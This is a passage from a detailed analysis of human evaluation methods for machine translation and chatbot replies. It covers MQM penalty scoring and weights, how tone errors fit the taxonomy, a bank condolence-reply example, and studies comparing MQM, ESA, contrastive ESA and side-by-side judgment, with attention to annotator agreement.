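Penalty total = sum of (number of faults × severity points × type weight)

Penalty per 1,000 words = penalty total × 1,000 / word count

Raw score = 100 − (100 × penalty total / word count)

The organisation decides in advance how many points it will tolerate. Lommel and colleagues use 10 points per 1,000 words as an example, which allows ten minor faults or two major ones and gives a raw pass mark of 99. A client buying legal translation might tolerate only 5 points, and one buying user-to-user technical help might accept 28. In many systems, a translation with a single critical fault fails, whatever its total.

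Lommel and colleagues describe the raw score as the share of the text free of errors, which is true only if each penalty point stands for one faulty word. A major error counts as five words regardless of its length, and five critical errors in a 100-word reply would give a score of −25.

Since the raw pass marks all crowd together just below 100, users can convert the result to a more readable scale:

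Calibrated score = 100 − penalty per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) / points tolerated

If a client tolerates 20 penalty points and wants a pass mark of 85, a text with 15.6 penalty points scores 100 − 15.6 × 15 / 20, or 88.3. The conversion makes the score easier to read but doesn't change which texts pass.

### Where tone fits in the taxonomy

MQM has no error type called "tone". The closest types are mostly under style and audience appropriateness. The definitions below follow a 2018 draft on the W3C group's page, *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, and the bank examples are invented.

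| Type | Definition | Example in a bank's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The text "has stylistic problems" | A jokey answer to a report of fraud |
| Register | More or less formal than the brief or general convention requires | "mum" for "mother" |
| Grammatical register | Pronouns or verb forms with the wrong formality | *du* for *Sie* |
| Company style | Breaks the organisation's own style rules | A first name where the rules require a surname |
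| Awkward | Written in an awkward style | A sentence with five subordinate clauses |
| Inconsistent style | Style varies within the text | A formal opening and a chatty ending |
| Offensive | Offensive according to the brief | A swear word |
| End-user suitability | Unsuitable for the user, for reasons other than the user's locale | An account of probate that only a lawyer could follow |
| Culture-specific reference | A cultural reference the readers will not understand | A baseball metaphor in a letter to Germany |

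An annotator could mark "Great news" under several error types. The general style type fits better than register. The phrase is too informal for a letter about a death, but a formal version, such as "We are delighted to inform you", would be just as bad. The draft's example of a style error is a humorous advertisement that becomes heavy and serious in translation. End-user suitability is also possible, since the phrase is unsuitable for someone in mourning, and company style applies if the bank's style guide bans celebratory openings.

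The group had trouble placing these types. In the 2018 draft, the entry for register puts it under fluency, but the entry for style lists it as a subtype of style. Grammatical register appears under accuracy in one place and fluency in another. *MQM Top Level (2020-06-06)* (2020), a working list with editors' notes from the W3C MQM Community Group, moved both to style. One note describes fluency errors as "binary", whereas annotators need guidance on whether something is a style error at all. In another, an editor asks for clarification of how register differs from terminology. Google's scheme keeps register under fluency and restricts it to grammatical forms such as pronouns, so "mum" would have to go under "awkward", its only style type.

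More recent versions are tidier, but their categories can still overlap. A help page from the translation company Lilt lists "language register" under style, and only culture-specific references and offensive content under audience appropriateness. *What is MQM*, a guide from another company, Smartling, lists "inappropriate language style" under style errors and content inappropriate for the target audience under audience errors. An annotator could defend labeling "Great news" as either a style error or an audience error.

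The choice of label affects the score only if error types have different weights, as when the bank has doubled the weight of audience appropriateness but not of style. The bank also uses labels to decide what to fix, so a report of 50 register errors could lead its developers to work on informal vocabulary when it is cheerfulness that upsets customers. In 2026, Apple researchers tested how well annotators agree on register errors.

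### Six minor slips against one major fault

Suppose the bank's brief specifies formal English, a short condolence, the closing date and a reference number. Two versions of the bank's chatbot each write Ms Hall a 50-word reply. Neither reply is a translation.

The informal reply reads: "Hi Sarah, we were very sorry to hear about your mum. We closed her account on 3 March, and the £2,140 in it should land in yours within three working days. If anything looks off, just give us a shout and quote reference 40718. Bye for now, the Bereavement Team."

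The formal reply reads: "Dear Ms Hall, we were very sorry to learn of your mother's death. The great news is that we closed her account on 3 March, and £2,140 will reach yours within three working days. If anything is wrong, please telephone us and quote reference 40718. Yours sincerely, the Bereavement Team."

In the informal reply, an annotator marks six minor register errors: "Hi Sarah", "mum", "land in", "looks off", "just give us a shout" and "Bye for now". In the formal reply, the same annotator marks "The great news is that" as one major style error. Every error type has a weight of 1.

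| | Informal reply | Formal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 6 minor | 1 major |
| Penalty with major faults at 5 points | 6 | 5 |
| Raw score | 88 | 90 |
| Penalty with major faults at 10 points | 6 | 10 |
| Raw score | 88 | 80 |

The formal reply scores better with the default weights, but the informal reply scores better if a major fault carries a penalty of 10 points. The two tie at 6. The faults and their severity grades are the same in each case, so perfect agreement between annotators would not settle which chatbot is better. The order would also change if the annotator graded the tone fault as critical, or if the bank doubled the weight of general style errors but not of register errors.

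A rater asked for a preference would also have to weigh the six slips against the one bad phrase, but MQM makes the trade-off explicit and applies it to every reply. Anyone who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate.

### What justifies a weight

Lommel and colleagues recommend that penalties rise exponentially with severity because the risk to the user does, but they leave the exact numbers to each organisation. According to Liu and colleagues, the certification exam for Canadian translators deducts 10 points for a major translation error and 5 for a minor language error. That ratio is two to one, compared with five to one in MQM. On the exam's scale, the informal reply would lose 30 points and the formal one 10.

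In the paper by Lommel and colleagues, one organisation describes how it fitted its weights to experience. Its evaluators had marked errors for years but decided whether a translation was acceptable by overall impression. Some translations failed with two or three errors, while others passed with twenty. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which translations became unacceptable, then tried several sets of weights and kept the weights that came closest to that threshold. Evaluators still report whether each score matches their impression of the translation.

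Fitting weights to evaluators' overall judgments is more defensible than picking round numbers, but the weights are then only as valid as those judgments. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers' overall scores fell far more for refusals than for factual errors, and a bank that fitted its weights to such scores would build in the same priorities. Professional evaluators may well judge better than crowdworkers. Averaging many past decisions also removes some of individual raters' inconsistency, but not a bias they share. A bank could instead fit its weights to outcomes such as complaints or repeat calls after each kind of fault.

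### A tone with no faulty span

Even well-chosen weights only help if annotators have spans to mark. The reply "Dear Ms Hall, we have closed the account. The reference is 40718. Yours sincerely, the Bereavement Team" contains no word that an editor would strike out, but it is cold because it is so short and offers no condolence. The annotator can record an omission if the brief requires a condolence, but otherwise can only highlight the entire reply.

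The six slips in the informal reply create the opposite problem, because they arguably come from one decision, to write as a friend would. MQM lets users reduce the penalty for a repeated error only when the wording is the same, and these six phrases all differ, so each counts in full. The more consistently the reply keeps to its informal tone, the higher its penalty. Correcting only "mum" and "Bye for now" would lower the penalty to 4 points, but "Hi Sarah" would then sound odd alongside "your mother".

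The W3C group acknowledged part of this problem in 2018. It advised evaluators to generally judge inconsistent style across the whole text, because it affects long stretches. It gave similar advice for coherence, but added that anyone who calls a text incoherent should be able to point to specific passages. It is reasonable to ask for similar evidence about tone, as long as evaluators can also cite an omission, such as a missing condolence. A bank could follow Colina and have annotators mark spans and separately rate the tone of the whole reply. It would then have to choose and justify another weight for that rating.

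### Short replies and long documents

Dividing by length implies that a client who accepts one fault on one page will accept seven on seven pages. But a large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators found the scores too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones. They would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, and a seven-page sample for three or four. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have noticed some errors become more alert to the next ones.

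Lommel and colleagues' multi-range theory uses a different method for each range of sample size. From about 300 words to about 5,000, the ordinary formula works, but it is accurate only near the length for which the organisation set its threshold. For larger samples they recommend a logarithmic curve, under which the number of tolerated errors rises more slowly as the text gets longer. An organisation finds its curve by asking quality managers how many errors they would accept at several lengths. Lommel and colleagues say that all their surveys showed the same pattern, but they don't report how many people answered or how closely the answers agreed. The curve also describes readers' overall impressions, so it depends on holistic judgment, as the weights do.

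For samples shorter than about 250 words, the paper advises against an ordinary quality score unless the sample is the complete text, though one of its charts puts the limit nearer 500 words. It recommends statistical quality control, which manufacturers use to accept or reject a large batch after inspecting a few items. This method gives the probability of rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one, but it doesn't score the items inspected. The paper doesn't explain how to apply the method to translation and lists a practical version as future work.

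Scores from short samples are unreliable. Suppose a chatbot averages 10 minor faults per 1,000 words, just good enough to pass, and the faults fall at random. About 61% of its 50-word replies would have no faults and score 100. The other 39% would have at least one, which amounts to 20 or more points per 1,000 words, and would fail. The difference between a perfect reply and a failed one would be due to chance, so the bank could not use it to judge the chatbot.

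Lommel and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores became fairly stable only above 200 sentences, or 3,400 words, which is equivalent to 68 replies of 50 words. In a sample of that size, the same chatbot's count would usually fall between about 7 and 13 faults per 1,000 words. The range would be wider if the chatbot tends to repeat the same faults, because clustered faults make the count less stable.

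The exception for complete texts matters here, since a 50-word reply is usually the whole text. If the bank only wants to know whether this reply is fit to send to Ms Hall, it isn't sampling anything, but the annotators may still disagree about the reply. Lommel and colleagues consider such disagreement a property of language rather than a failing of the annotators, and remark that over a single segment "two linguists are bound to have three opinions". For this reason, two reviewers mark each passage of about 250 words in the American Translators Association's exam. A bank could do the same with short replies, but this would double the cost.

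### Marking errors without a source text

Most chatbot replies have no source text, so an annotator can't compare the tenor of the original with that of the translation, as House does, and has to judge it against the brief instead. Accuracy means agreement with the facts, such as the date in the bank's records, rather than with a source text. Most of the error types that concern tone still apply, because the 2018 draft uses style, register, company style and end-user suitability for original texts as well as translations.

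Picinini and Castilho tested how much annotators miss when they can't see the source text. Four of eBay's professional translators judged Brazilian Portuguese machine translations of English travel reviews and eBay help pages. One task covered 41 sentences translated by Microsoft's system, and the other covered 83 sentences, each translated by both Microsoft and DeepL. The translators gave ratings from 1 to 5 and marked errors using Google's version of MQM. They saw only the Portuguese at first, then repeated the work a week later with the English beside it.

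| Average of four translators | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft alone: rating | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Microsoft alone: errors (major) | 24 (11) | 29 (9) |
| Microsoft in the comparison: rating | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Microsoft in the comparison: errors (major) | 43 (27) | 43 (24) |
| DeepL in the comparison: rating | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepL in the comparison: errors (major) | 15 (5) | 13 (4) |

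The averages barely changed. All four translators rated DeepL higher and marked fewer errors in its output, both with and without the source. It had fewer major and fewer minor errors on average, so no positive weights could reverse the result. Picinini and Castilho also classified all 333 reported errors and concluded that 98% could be detected from the Portuguese alone. The exceptions were mostly plausible sentences with the wrong meaning, such as one that called a steep ridge "incredible". In the bank's reply, a similar error would be a fluent sentence with the wrong closing date.

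The individual results varied much more than the averages. In Microsoft's half of the comparison, one translator marked 29 errors without the source and 13 with it, while another's count rose from 28 to 36 with the source. Everyone worked without the source first and with it a week later, so they may have remembered their earlier marks, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they are.

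The translators disagreed even more with each other. In the 732-word Microsoft task without the source, they found 23, 20, 6 and 46 errors. With major errors at 5 points and minor ones at 1, these come to 75, 77, 19 and 205 points per 1,000 words. The strictest annotator's penalty was more than ten times the most lenient one's, which is hard to reconcile with the multi-range theory, in which low agreement stops doing serious harm above about 300 words. The annotators' ratings ranged only from 2.9 to 4.4, in the same order of strictness, although a five-point scale leaves less room to differ. A bank would do better to have the same annotators judge both chatbots, because a change of annotator could easily outweigh a real difference between the systems.

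The study doesn't report faults of tone separately, and its version of MQM barely covers them. *Evaluating Intralingual Machine Translation Quality* (Deilen, Hernández Garrido and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to tone. It adapts MQM to evaluate rewrites of standard German into Plain Language, a simplified form that explains expert subjects to lay readers. The annotators compared each rewrite with the original article, so they had a source text even though both texts were in German.

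GPT-4o and three models from SUMM AI, a company that specialises in simplified German, each rewrote the same 30 articles from a German health publisher. Two of the SUMM AI models had extra training on health texts. Five student assistants trained in this kind of translation annotated the 120 rewrites. They first tried a draft taxonomy on six rewrites, then met the project leaders to discuss unclear cases, add missing error types and remove those they had hardly used.

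They recorded 2,852 accuracy errors, 2,838 errors of linguistic convention, 936 of terminology and 777 of audience appropriateness. The audience errors included *du* where adult readers would expect *Sie*, a childlike sentence that described the lining of the uterus as "going away", and needless repetition, which the researchers considered potentially stigmatising. The two health-trained models had the highest rates of audience errors, at 6.61 and 6.15 per 1,000 tokens (roughly, words), compared with 2.82 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o made 40.86 accuracy errors per 1,000 tokens, compared with 7.98 for the better health-trained model, a contrast that a single error total would hide.

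Some of the accuracy gap comes from dividing errors by the length of the rewrite. GPT-4o's rewrites were about a fifth as long as the originals, so each of its errors counted for more. Dividing by the length of the originals instead, as J2450 does, gives about 8.9 accuracy errors for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the better health-trained model. GPT-4o is still worse, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 5. A chatbot reply has no original to divide by, so a short reply with one fault will always score worse than a longer one with the same fault.

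The taxonomy worked least well for the faults closest to tone. Deilen and colleagues tried to divide audience appropriateness into end-user suitability, modality and stigmatising content. The annotators could recognise risky passages but could not confidently assign them to a subtype, and the researchers concluded that this would require tests with real readers. Audience appropriateness ended up as the only main category without subtypes. Some sentences also switched to addressing readers directly, as in "You talk to the doctor". The annotators first marked these as unclassifiable, but the project leaders later moved them to audience appropriateness because the original article contained no such call to action. Without a source article, the project leaders would have needed a brief that said whether the text was meant to give advice.

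The study can't show how reliable the annotations are, because the annotators settled on labels by discussion and the researchers calculated no agreement figure. The researchers regard consensus as a form of agreement, but it doesn't show how often the annotators disagreed beforehand or who gave way. The researchers also didn't grade severity, so each of the 777 audience errors counts equally, whether it is a stray *du* or a phrase that humiliates the reader.

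## Google's 2021 comparison of error marking with overall ratings

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a campaign in which companies and research groups translate the same texts by machine and people judge the results. From 2017 the judges gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 100. Most judges were researchers or crowdworkers because money was short. Some developers had announced that machines now translated news as well as people, and critics blamed such claims on poor judging.

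In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google tested whether better judging would change the results. They reasoned that every overall score depends on the errors a judge has noticed, even if the judge never lists them. A hurried judge may miss some errors and weigh the rest badly. Their comparison made error annotation the reference method in machine translation research.

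### Four sets of judgments on the same translations

The researchers took ten sets of translations from the 2020 campaign for each of two language directions, English to German (1,418 segments) and Chinese to English (2,000 segments). All the texts were news. People wrote three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

The campaign's own scores were the baseline. Crowdworkers had compared each Chinese-to-English output with a human translation, and researchers and translators had compared each English-to-German output with the source. Freitag and colleagues then collected three new sets of judgments. In the first, crowdworkers gave each segment a single SQM (Scalar Quality Metric) score, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect meaning and grammar. In the second, six professional translators per language direction used the same scale. In the third, six other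 professionals per direction marked errors with MQM, which assigns 5 points to a major error and 1 to most minor ones. Three professionals judged every segment under each method, with the whole document in view. The two rounds of SQM cost about the same, and MQM cost three times as much.

The table shows where each method placed the human translations. It also gives the number of system pairs that each method put in the same order as MQM, calculated from the published scores.

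| | WMT campaign, 0–100 | Crowdworkers, SQM | Professionals, SQM | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places of human translations, English–German | 1, 4 and 10 | 1, 2 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Places of human translations, Chinese–English | 9 (of 9) | 2 and 7 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Pairs in MQM's order, English–German | 29 of 45 | 41 of 45 | 44 of 45 | – |
| Pairs in MQM's order, Chinese–English | 18 of 36 | 27 of 45 | 44 of 45, one tie | – |

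For Chinese to English, the campaign's ranking matched MQM's no better than chance. The campaign scored only one of the two human translations and ranked it last, behind eight machine systems. The two rankings also ordered the machine systems differently. In German, Online-B fell from fifth in the campaign's ranking to ninth under MQM, while eTranslation rose from ninth to sixth.

The German translation that the campaign ranked last was an existing human translation that linguists had reworded as heavily as they could. Professionals placed it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. That would explain why crowdworkers using SQM placed the reworded version fifth, but the campaign's German judges, who placed it even lower, were researchers and translators.

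### Expertise or error marking

In the campaign, researchers and crowdworkers gave scores, while in the MQM exercise professionals marked errors. The SQM ratings help separate the effect of changing the judges from the effect of changing the method, because crowdworkers and professionals used the same scale.

Crowdworkers using SQM ranked 22 pairs of systems differently from professionals using MQM, 4 in German and 18 in English. When professionals used SQM, 20 of those disagreements disappeared, one remained and one became a tie. By this count, expertise alone accounts for about nine-tenths of the change in ranking between crowd SQM and professional MQM. The professionals' SQM scores also separated the systems more clearly, with averages for the German translations ranging from 3.32 to 5.16, compared with 4.85 to 5.31 for the crowdworkers.

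Nine-tenths is probably too high. Freitag and colleagues chose MQM's weights partly because they ranked the systems in the same order as the professionals' SQM ratings. None of the weightings they list with major errors at 10 points produced that order. Some of the agreement between the two methods therefore came from the choice of weights. For Chinese to English, each segment also had three professional SQM ratings but only one from a crowdworker, so the professionals' averages were less noisy. In German, the human translators lost fewer points than any machine for both major and minor errors, so the weight chosen for major errors can't explain their success.

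The crowdworkers didn't use MQM, so the study can't show whether error marking would have made up for their lack of expertise. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had a list of errors to check for but still missed most of the factual errors in confidently written answers.

Freitag and colleagues conceded that professional SQM "seems to be sufficient" for a campaign like WMT, but argued that MQM would be necessary as systems became harder to tell apart. Their example was two Chinese–English systems, from Tencent and DiDi, that were only 0.04 points apart on SQM. In the results table, the two are 0.29 points apart on MQM, but MQM has a longer scale. As a share of the distance between the best and worst of the ten systems, the gap was only slightly larger on MQM (about 12%) than on SQM (about 9%).

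Professional SQM and MQM ranked the systems almost identically, but the correlation between their scores for individual segments was only about 0.5. Averaging over many segments hides such differences. In an earlier version of the paper, Freitag and colleagues used simulated campaigns to estimate that a dependable ranking needs 951 MQM ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. For a fixed budget, the ranking was more accurate when annotators judged three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they judged longer stretches of fewer documents.

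All these results concern overall translation quality, not tone. Register errors, which Google's scheme defines narrowly, made up only 0.6% of the errors in German and 0.4% in English. Awkward style was more common, at 14.6% and 5.7%, though one of the six German annotators barely used that category. Ranking the systems by accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as the full score, so a system could have been consistently tactless without losing its place.

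### Two agreement figures for the same annotations

The case for MQM's reliability rests largely on the agreement figures that Freitag and colleagues reported for pairs of professionals. The brackets show the figures for the pairs that agreed least and most.

| | MQM | Professional SQM |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.584 (0.536–0.663) | 0.304 (0.221–0.447) |
| Chinese–English | 0.412 (0.356–0.488) | 0.169 (0.008–0.517) |

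*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) calculated agreement on the same English–German annotations as a benchmark for its own, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.208 for segments and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.456 for spans. Because the annotations were the same, the difference between 0.584 and 0.208 must come from how each team measured agreement.

To compare MQM with the seven-point SQM scale, Freitag and colleagues sorted each annotator's penalty for a segment into seven bins. The first bin was for no penalty, the second for penalties up to 5 points, the third for penalties up to 10, and so on to 25. Two annotators counted as agreeing even if one marked only a misplaced comma (0.1 points) and the other a serious mistranslation (5 points). The German translations averaged between 0.75 and 2.99 points per segment, so most segments probably fell into the first two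 bins.

With so few bins in regular use, annotators would often agree by chance. Freitag and colleagues don't name their agreement measure or mention a correction for chance. If 0.584 is the share of segments that two annotators put in the same bin, and they would agree on 47.5% by chance, kappa is (0.584 − 0.475) / 0.525, or about 0.21. A chance rate of 47.5% is plausible, because two annotators who each split the segments evenly between the first two bins would agree by chance 50% of the time. The two figures could then describe the same level of agreement, with only one of them corrected for chance.

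This explanation is likely but not certain, because Yan and colleagues don't say which segment labels they compared. The lowest SQM agreement in the table, 0.008, is evidence against it. As raw agreement, that figure would mean two professionals chose the same rating on fewer than 1% of segments, which would be strange, but it would be unremarkable if corrected for chance. If the table is already corrected for chance, the gap between 0.584 and 0.208 must come from how the two teams grouped the annotations.

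The bins also complicate the comparison with SQM. The professionals' SQM averages suggest that their ratings were spread over several points of the scale, which makes an exact match by chance less likely than when two bins hold most of the scores. MQM might still show higher agreement after correction for chance. If SQM ratings were spread evenly over four points, chance agreement would be 25%, and 0.304 would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.07. MQM's advantage would then be real but much smaller than the raw figures of 0.584 for MQM and 0.304 for SQM suggest.

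Yan and colleagues also asked six experts to choose the better translation in 40 pairs, each with one version by GPT-4 and one by a professional translator. On average, two experts agreed on 62% of the pairs, a kappa of about 0.2 after allowing for how often each side won. The researchers then switched to MQM, hoping for clearer results. They trained their annotators in two rounds and had two more experts review and correct the marks. Kappa averaged 0.32 across eight translation tasks and was 0.26 for general texts from Chinese to English, the direction of the preference test. The 40 pairs came from only two documents, and the kappas concern different kinds of decision. Even so, MQM's advantage looks modest for so much extra work, especially as the reviewers could see the earlier marks, which may have raised agreement.

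### ESA, or error marking without error types

MQM was expensive, and trained annotators were impossible to find for some languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper method, ESA, which drops MQM's error types. Annotators grade each error span as minor or major, use a special tag for missing content, and then score the segment from 0 to 100.

The researchers wanted the annotator's own score because penalty points can be misleading. A text with four major errors gets twice the penalty of a text half as long with two, although their quality is the same. One mistake can also count twice. In one example, a machine translation used the wrong German verb for "entered", which made both the main verb and its auxiliary wrong, so the annotator marked two spans.

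The team used English–German translations by twelve machines and one human from WMT's 2023 campaign. Eight bilingual annotators applied ESA, and ten translators from another supplier repeated the ESA annotation. Ten professionals with MQM experience marked the same texts with MQM. The team used the original campaign's MQM annotations as the standard. ESA and the new MQM round each matched the standard's order for 74 of the 78 pairs of systems, and the older 0–100 ratings did worse. The MQM annotators were the specialists, so expertise can't explain ESA's success here.

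A typical annotator spent 34 seconds on a segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour, so ESA's labour cost was about a third of MQM's.

Kocmi and colleagues then compared agreement. They measured each annotator's consistency by having the same people repeat the work two months later. In the table, Kendall's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of segments, and Pearson's measures how closely the scores rise and fall together in a straight line.

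| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Same annotator: Kendall | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Same annotator: Pearson | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Same annotator: found an error in the same segment | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| Different annotators: Kendall | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Different annotators: Pearson | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Different annotators: found an error in the same segment | 66.6% | 40.1% |

The paper concludes that ESA has higher agreement than MQM both within and between annotators. Within annotators, ESA is higher on two of the three measures, but MQM has the higher Kendall correlation. ESA's Kendall correlations are also odd, because they imply that annotators matched another annotator's ranking better than their own from two months before. Correlations this low are probably too unstable to show which method makes annotators more consistent.

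The comparison between annotators favours ESA more clearly, but it was uneven. Both ESA groups used the same software and instructions. For MQM, the researchers compared their new annotations with the campaign's, which were made in different software with the translations in a different order. The campaign's annotators had also marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new ones marked only 0.53. The two ESA groups marked 0.45 and 1.00. Results can evidently depend more on who marks the errors than on which of the two methods they use.

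When Kocmi and colleagues compared the two rounds of MQM, 50.2% of the marked errors overlapped by at least one character, and 24.1% overlapped and had the same error category. The 50.2% overstates agreement, because the campaign's annotators had highlighted so much text that a new mark could easily touch one of theirs. When the same annotators repeated their own work, the overlap was 29.3%. A single set of MQM marks therefore misses many errors that another annotator, or the same one on another day, would have found.

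ESA's marks are also incomplete. As an attention check, the team replaced part of some translations with random words. MQM annotators highlighted 76% of these errors and ESA annotators only 56%. But ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM. Some had apparently noticed a problem and lowered the score without marking it. This would help with the cold reply to Ms Hall, which has no faulty phrase to highlight. ESA annotators could lower the overall score for coldness, though the bank would not learn why it was low. Calculating scores from ESA's marks alone produced a less accurate ranking, so the annotators' own scores added information.

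### The 2025 and 2026 campaigns

WMT adopted ESA in 2024. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all but two language pairs in the 2025 campaign, and MQM for those two. The 2021 and 2024 comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because both the systems and the way they are judged have changed.

The latest campaign, whose results WMT presented in October 2026, uses contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same text side by side. They still mark errors and score every translation from 0 to 100, rather than only choosing the best one. WMT (2026) announced the switch to contrastive evaluation as one of the year's largest changes. WMT also ranks automatic quality measures by how well they predict the human contrastive ESA scores.

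Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026) tested the method on English–Japanese translations by nine systems and a professional translator. They showed professional annotators one, two, three or four translations at a time, and recommended three. With three on screen, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. But individual annotators did not become more consistent. When they scored the same translation twice, their scores differed by an average of 9.7 points with one on screen and 10.5 with three. They also marked fewer errors with three, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may have come from less thorough marking.

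Clearer instructions helped almost as much. In a smaller trial, annotators judged one translation at a time, using either the old ESA instructions or a new version with a fuller tutorial and a description of each score range. The new version reduced the gap between annotators from 15.9 points to 13.4. A bank that already uses overall scores could make a similar change without asking anyone to compare replies.

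The contrastive experiment also undermines an old test of judging quality, which is whether the judges rank a human translation first. Kocmi and colleagues had assumed they should, and counted it against the older ratings when they didn't. The annotators in Zouhar and colleagues' study, who saw three translations on screen, ranked the human professional third of ten, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb.

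WMT's scores still measure overall translation quality, but register has become an explicit part of the task. WMT planned to give the 2026 systems instructions with each text, such as to turn a slangy post into formal language or use a particular form of "you", and to count ignored instructions as errors. However, the annotator instructions in Zouhar and colleagues' version of ESA give "stylistic issues that do not impact the core message" as an example of minor errors. Under these instructions, as under Google's definitions, "Great news" could be at most a minor error, and the annotator could show how bad it was only in the overall score.

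## Google's 2025 test of error marking against side-by-side choice

Contrastive ESA combines comparison with error marking, so its results can't show which of the two helps. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) partly separated them in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same professional translators judged the same translations in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time (single marking), marked errors in two translations shown together (paired marking), and chose the better of two without marking anything (plain choice).

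Plain side-by-side choice is a preference rating like those that chatbot developers collect. It is based on the theory of comparative judgment, which dates from a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The theory assumes that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they rate each one alone. Schools have used comparative judgment to assess essays, and best-worst scaling extends it to small sets of items.

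### Three judgments of the same translations

The texts were news articles from WMT's 2023 campaign, in 377 Chinese–English segments and 104 longer English–German ones. For each direction, the researchers picked five pairs of systems whose scores on an automatic quality measure did not reliably differ. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot faces a similarly hard comparison. Eight annotators worked on Chinese–English and ten on English–German. Three annotators judged each segment, the same three under every method.

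Both kinds of marking used MQM with Google's usual weights. For plain choice, annotators could rate either translation "better" or "much better", or rate the two about the same. The researchers reduced each annotator's judgment of a pair to better, equal or worse. For marking, the translation with the lower penalty counted as better, and the two were equal only if their penalties were identical.

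| Method | Translations on screen | Errors marked | Alpha, Chinese–English | Alpha, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single marking | 1 | Yes | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Paired marking | 2 | Yes | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Plain choice | 2 | No | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Annotators agreed little under every method. An alpha of 0.240 means that two annotators give the same verdict about half the time, compared with about a third by guessing, if they call 37% of pairs equal and split the rest evenly. The 37% figure comes from one pair of German systems under plain choice.

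For a bank choosing between ordinary error annotation and preference ratings, the relevant comparison is between single marking and plain choice, whose alphas differ by only 0.020 in Chinese and 0.006 in German. The other differences give a rough idea of how much comparing and marking each contribute. Showing annotators a second translation while they marked errors raised alpha by 0.033 in Chinese and 0.125 in German. Asking annotators who saw both translations to mark errors, rather than only choose the better one, raised it by 0.013 in Chinese and 0.119 in German.

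The researchers did not test the fourth combination, an overall score for one translation with no marks, so the study can't show how much marking or comparison achieves by itself. Single marking may also have involved some comparison. Each annotator judged every system's translation of a given text, as Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had recommended in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* to even out differences in harshness between annotators. An annotator who marked five versions of the same article probably remembered some of the earlier ones.

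### How firm the differences are

Song and colleagues give no confidence intervals for alpha. By a rough calculation, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.02 even if every comparison were independent, so the Chinese differences could well be chance. The German lead of 0.12 for paired marking is too large to dismiss as chance, but it rests on 104 segments from 30 documents, each used in five comparisons, so the true uncertainty is larger. The abstract lists higher agreement among the key findings, but according to the limitations section, showing translations side by side did "not significantly increase" agreement among experts.

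The Chinese sample also shrank, to 220 of its 377 segments and 16 of its 38 documents. One annotator marked about 6,900 errors in paired marking, by the published statistics, while the other seven averaged about 2,000, so the researchers dropped every segment this person had judged. Harshness alone doesn't necessarily change which translation scores better, because a harsh annotator penalises both. Excluding someone for unusual behaviour under one of the methods being tested could also make that method look better than it is. The researchers show that another of their measures barely changes when they include this annotator, but they don't publish the alphas for that case.

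Timing also complicates the comparison. Google had collected the single marks in 2023 for another purpose, and the researchers added the other two sets in 2024. By then the annotators had another year's experience and had already searched these translations for errors. Raters seeing the translations for the first time might agree less under plain choice.

Zouhar and colleagues provide a second estimate of the effect of comparison, because their annotators always marked errors and only the number of translations on screen changed. The gap between annotators was 20 points with one translation on screen, 19 with two, 17 with three and 19 with four. The 99% confidence intervals are about one point either way, so only the gap with three translations is clearly smaller than the gap with one, and it is not obvious why a fourth translation should undo the gain. Annotators were less consistent with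 themselves when they saw two translations than when they saw one. Their two scores for the same translation differed by an average of 14.1 points with two on screen and 9.7 with one. This is evidence against the idea that showing two texts together reliably makes judgments more consistent.

Although agreement on single segments was low, Song and colleagues' three methods ranked the same system higher in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, plain choice reversed the order by a margin that could be due to chance. Riley and colleagues had found the same contrast between small and large samples. Two annotators' rankings of English–Chinese systems had an average correlation of 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 across all the documents they shared.

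### Testing the explanations

Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors in one translation at a time is noisy because annotators flag a mistake in one translation and overlook the same mistake in another. They measured this by finding errors in wording that two translations shared, then checking whether the annotator had marked the error in both.

| Shared errors marked in both translations | Single marking | Paired marking |
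|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, systems shown together | 27% | 68% |
| Chinese–English, systems not shown together | 27% | 47% |
| English–German, systems shown together | 45% | 79% |
| English–German, systems not shown together | 46% | 64% |

The increase is large, but about half of it also appeared for systems that annotators never saw together. The researchers think that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' standards in general, though an extra year of practice could have had the same effect. The increase was larger for systems shown together, by about 21 percentage points in Chinese and 16 in German. This difference can more safely be attributed to seeing both translations at once.

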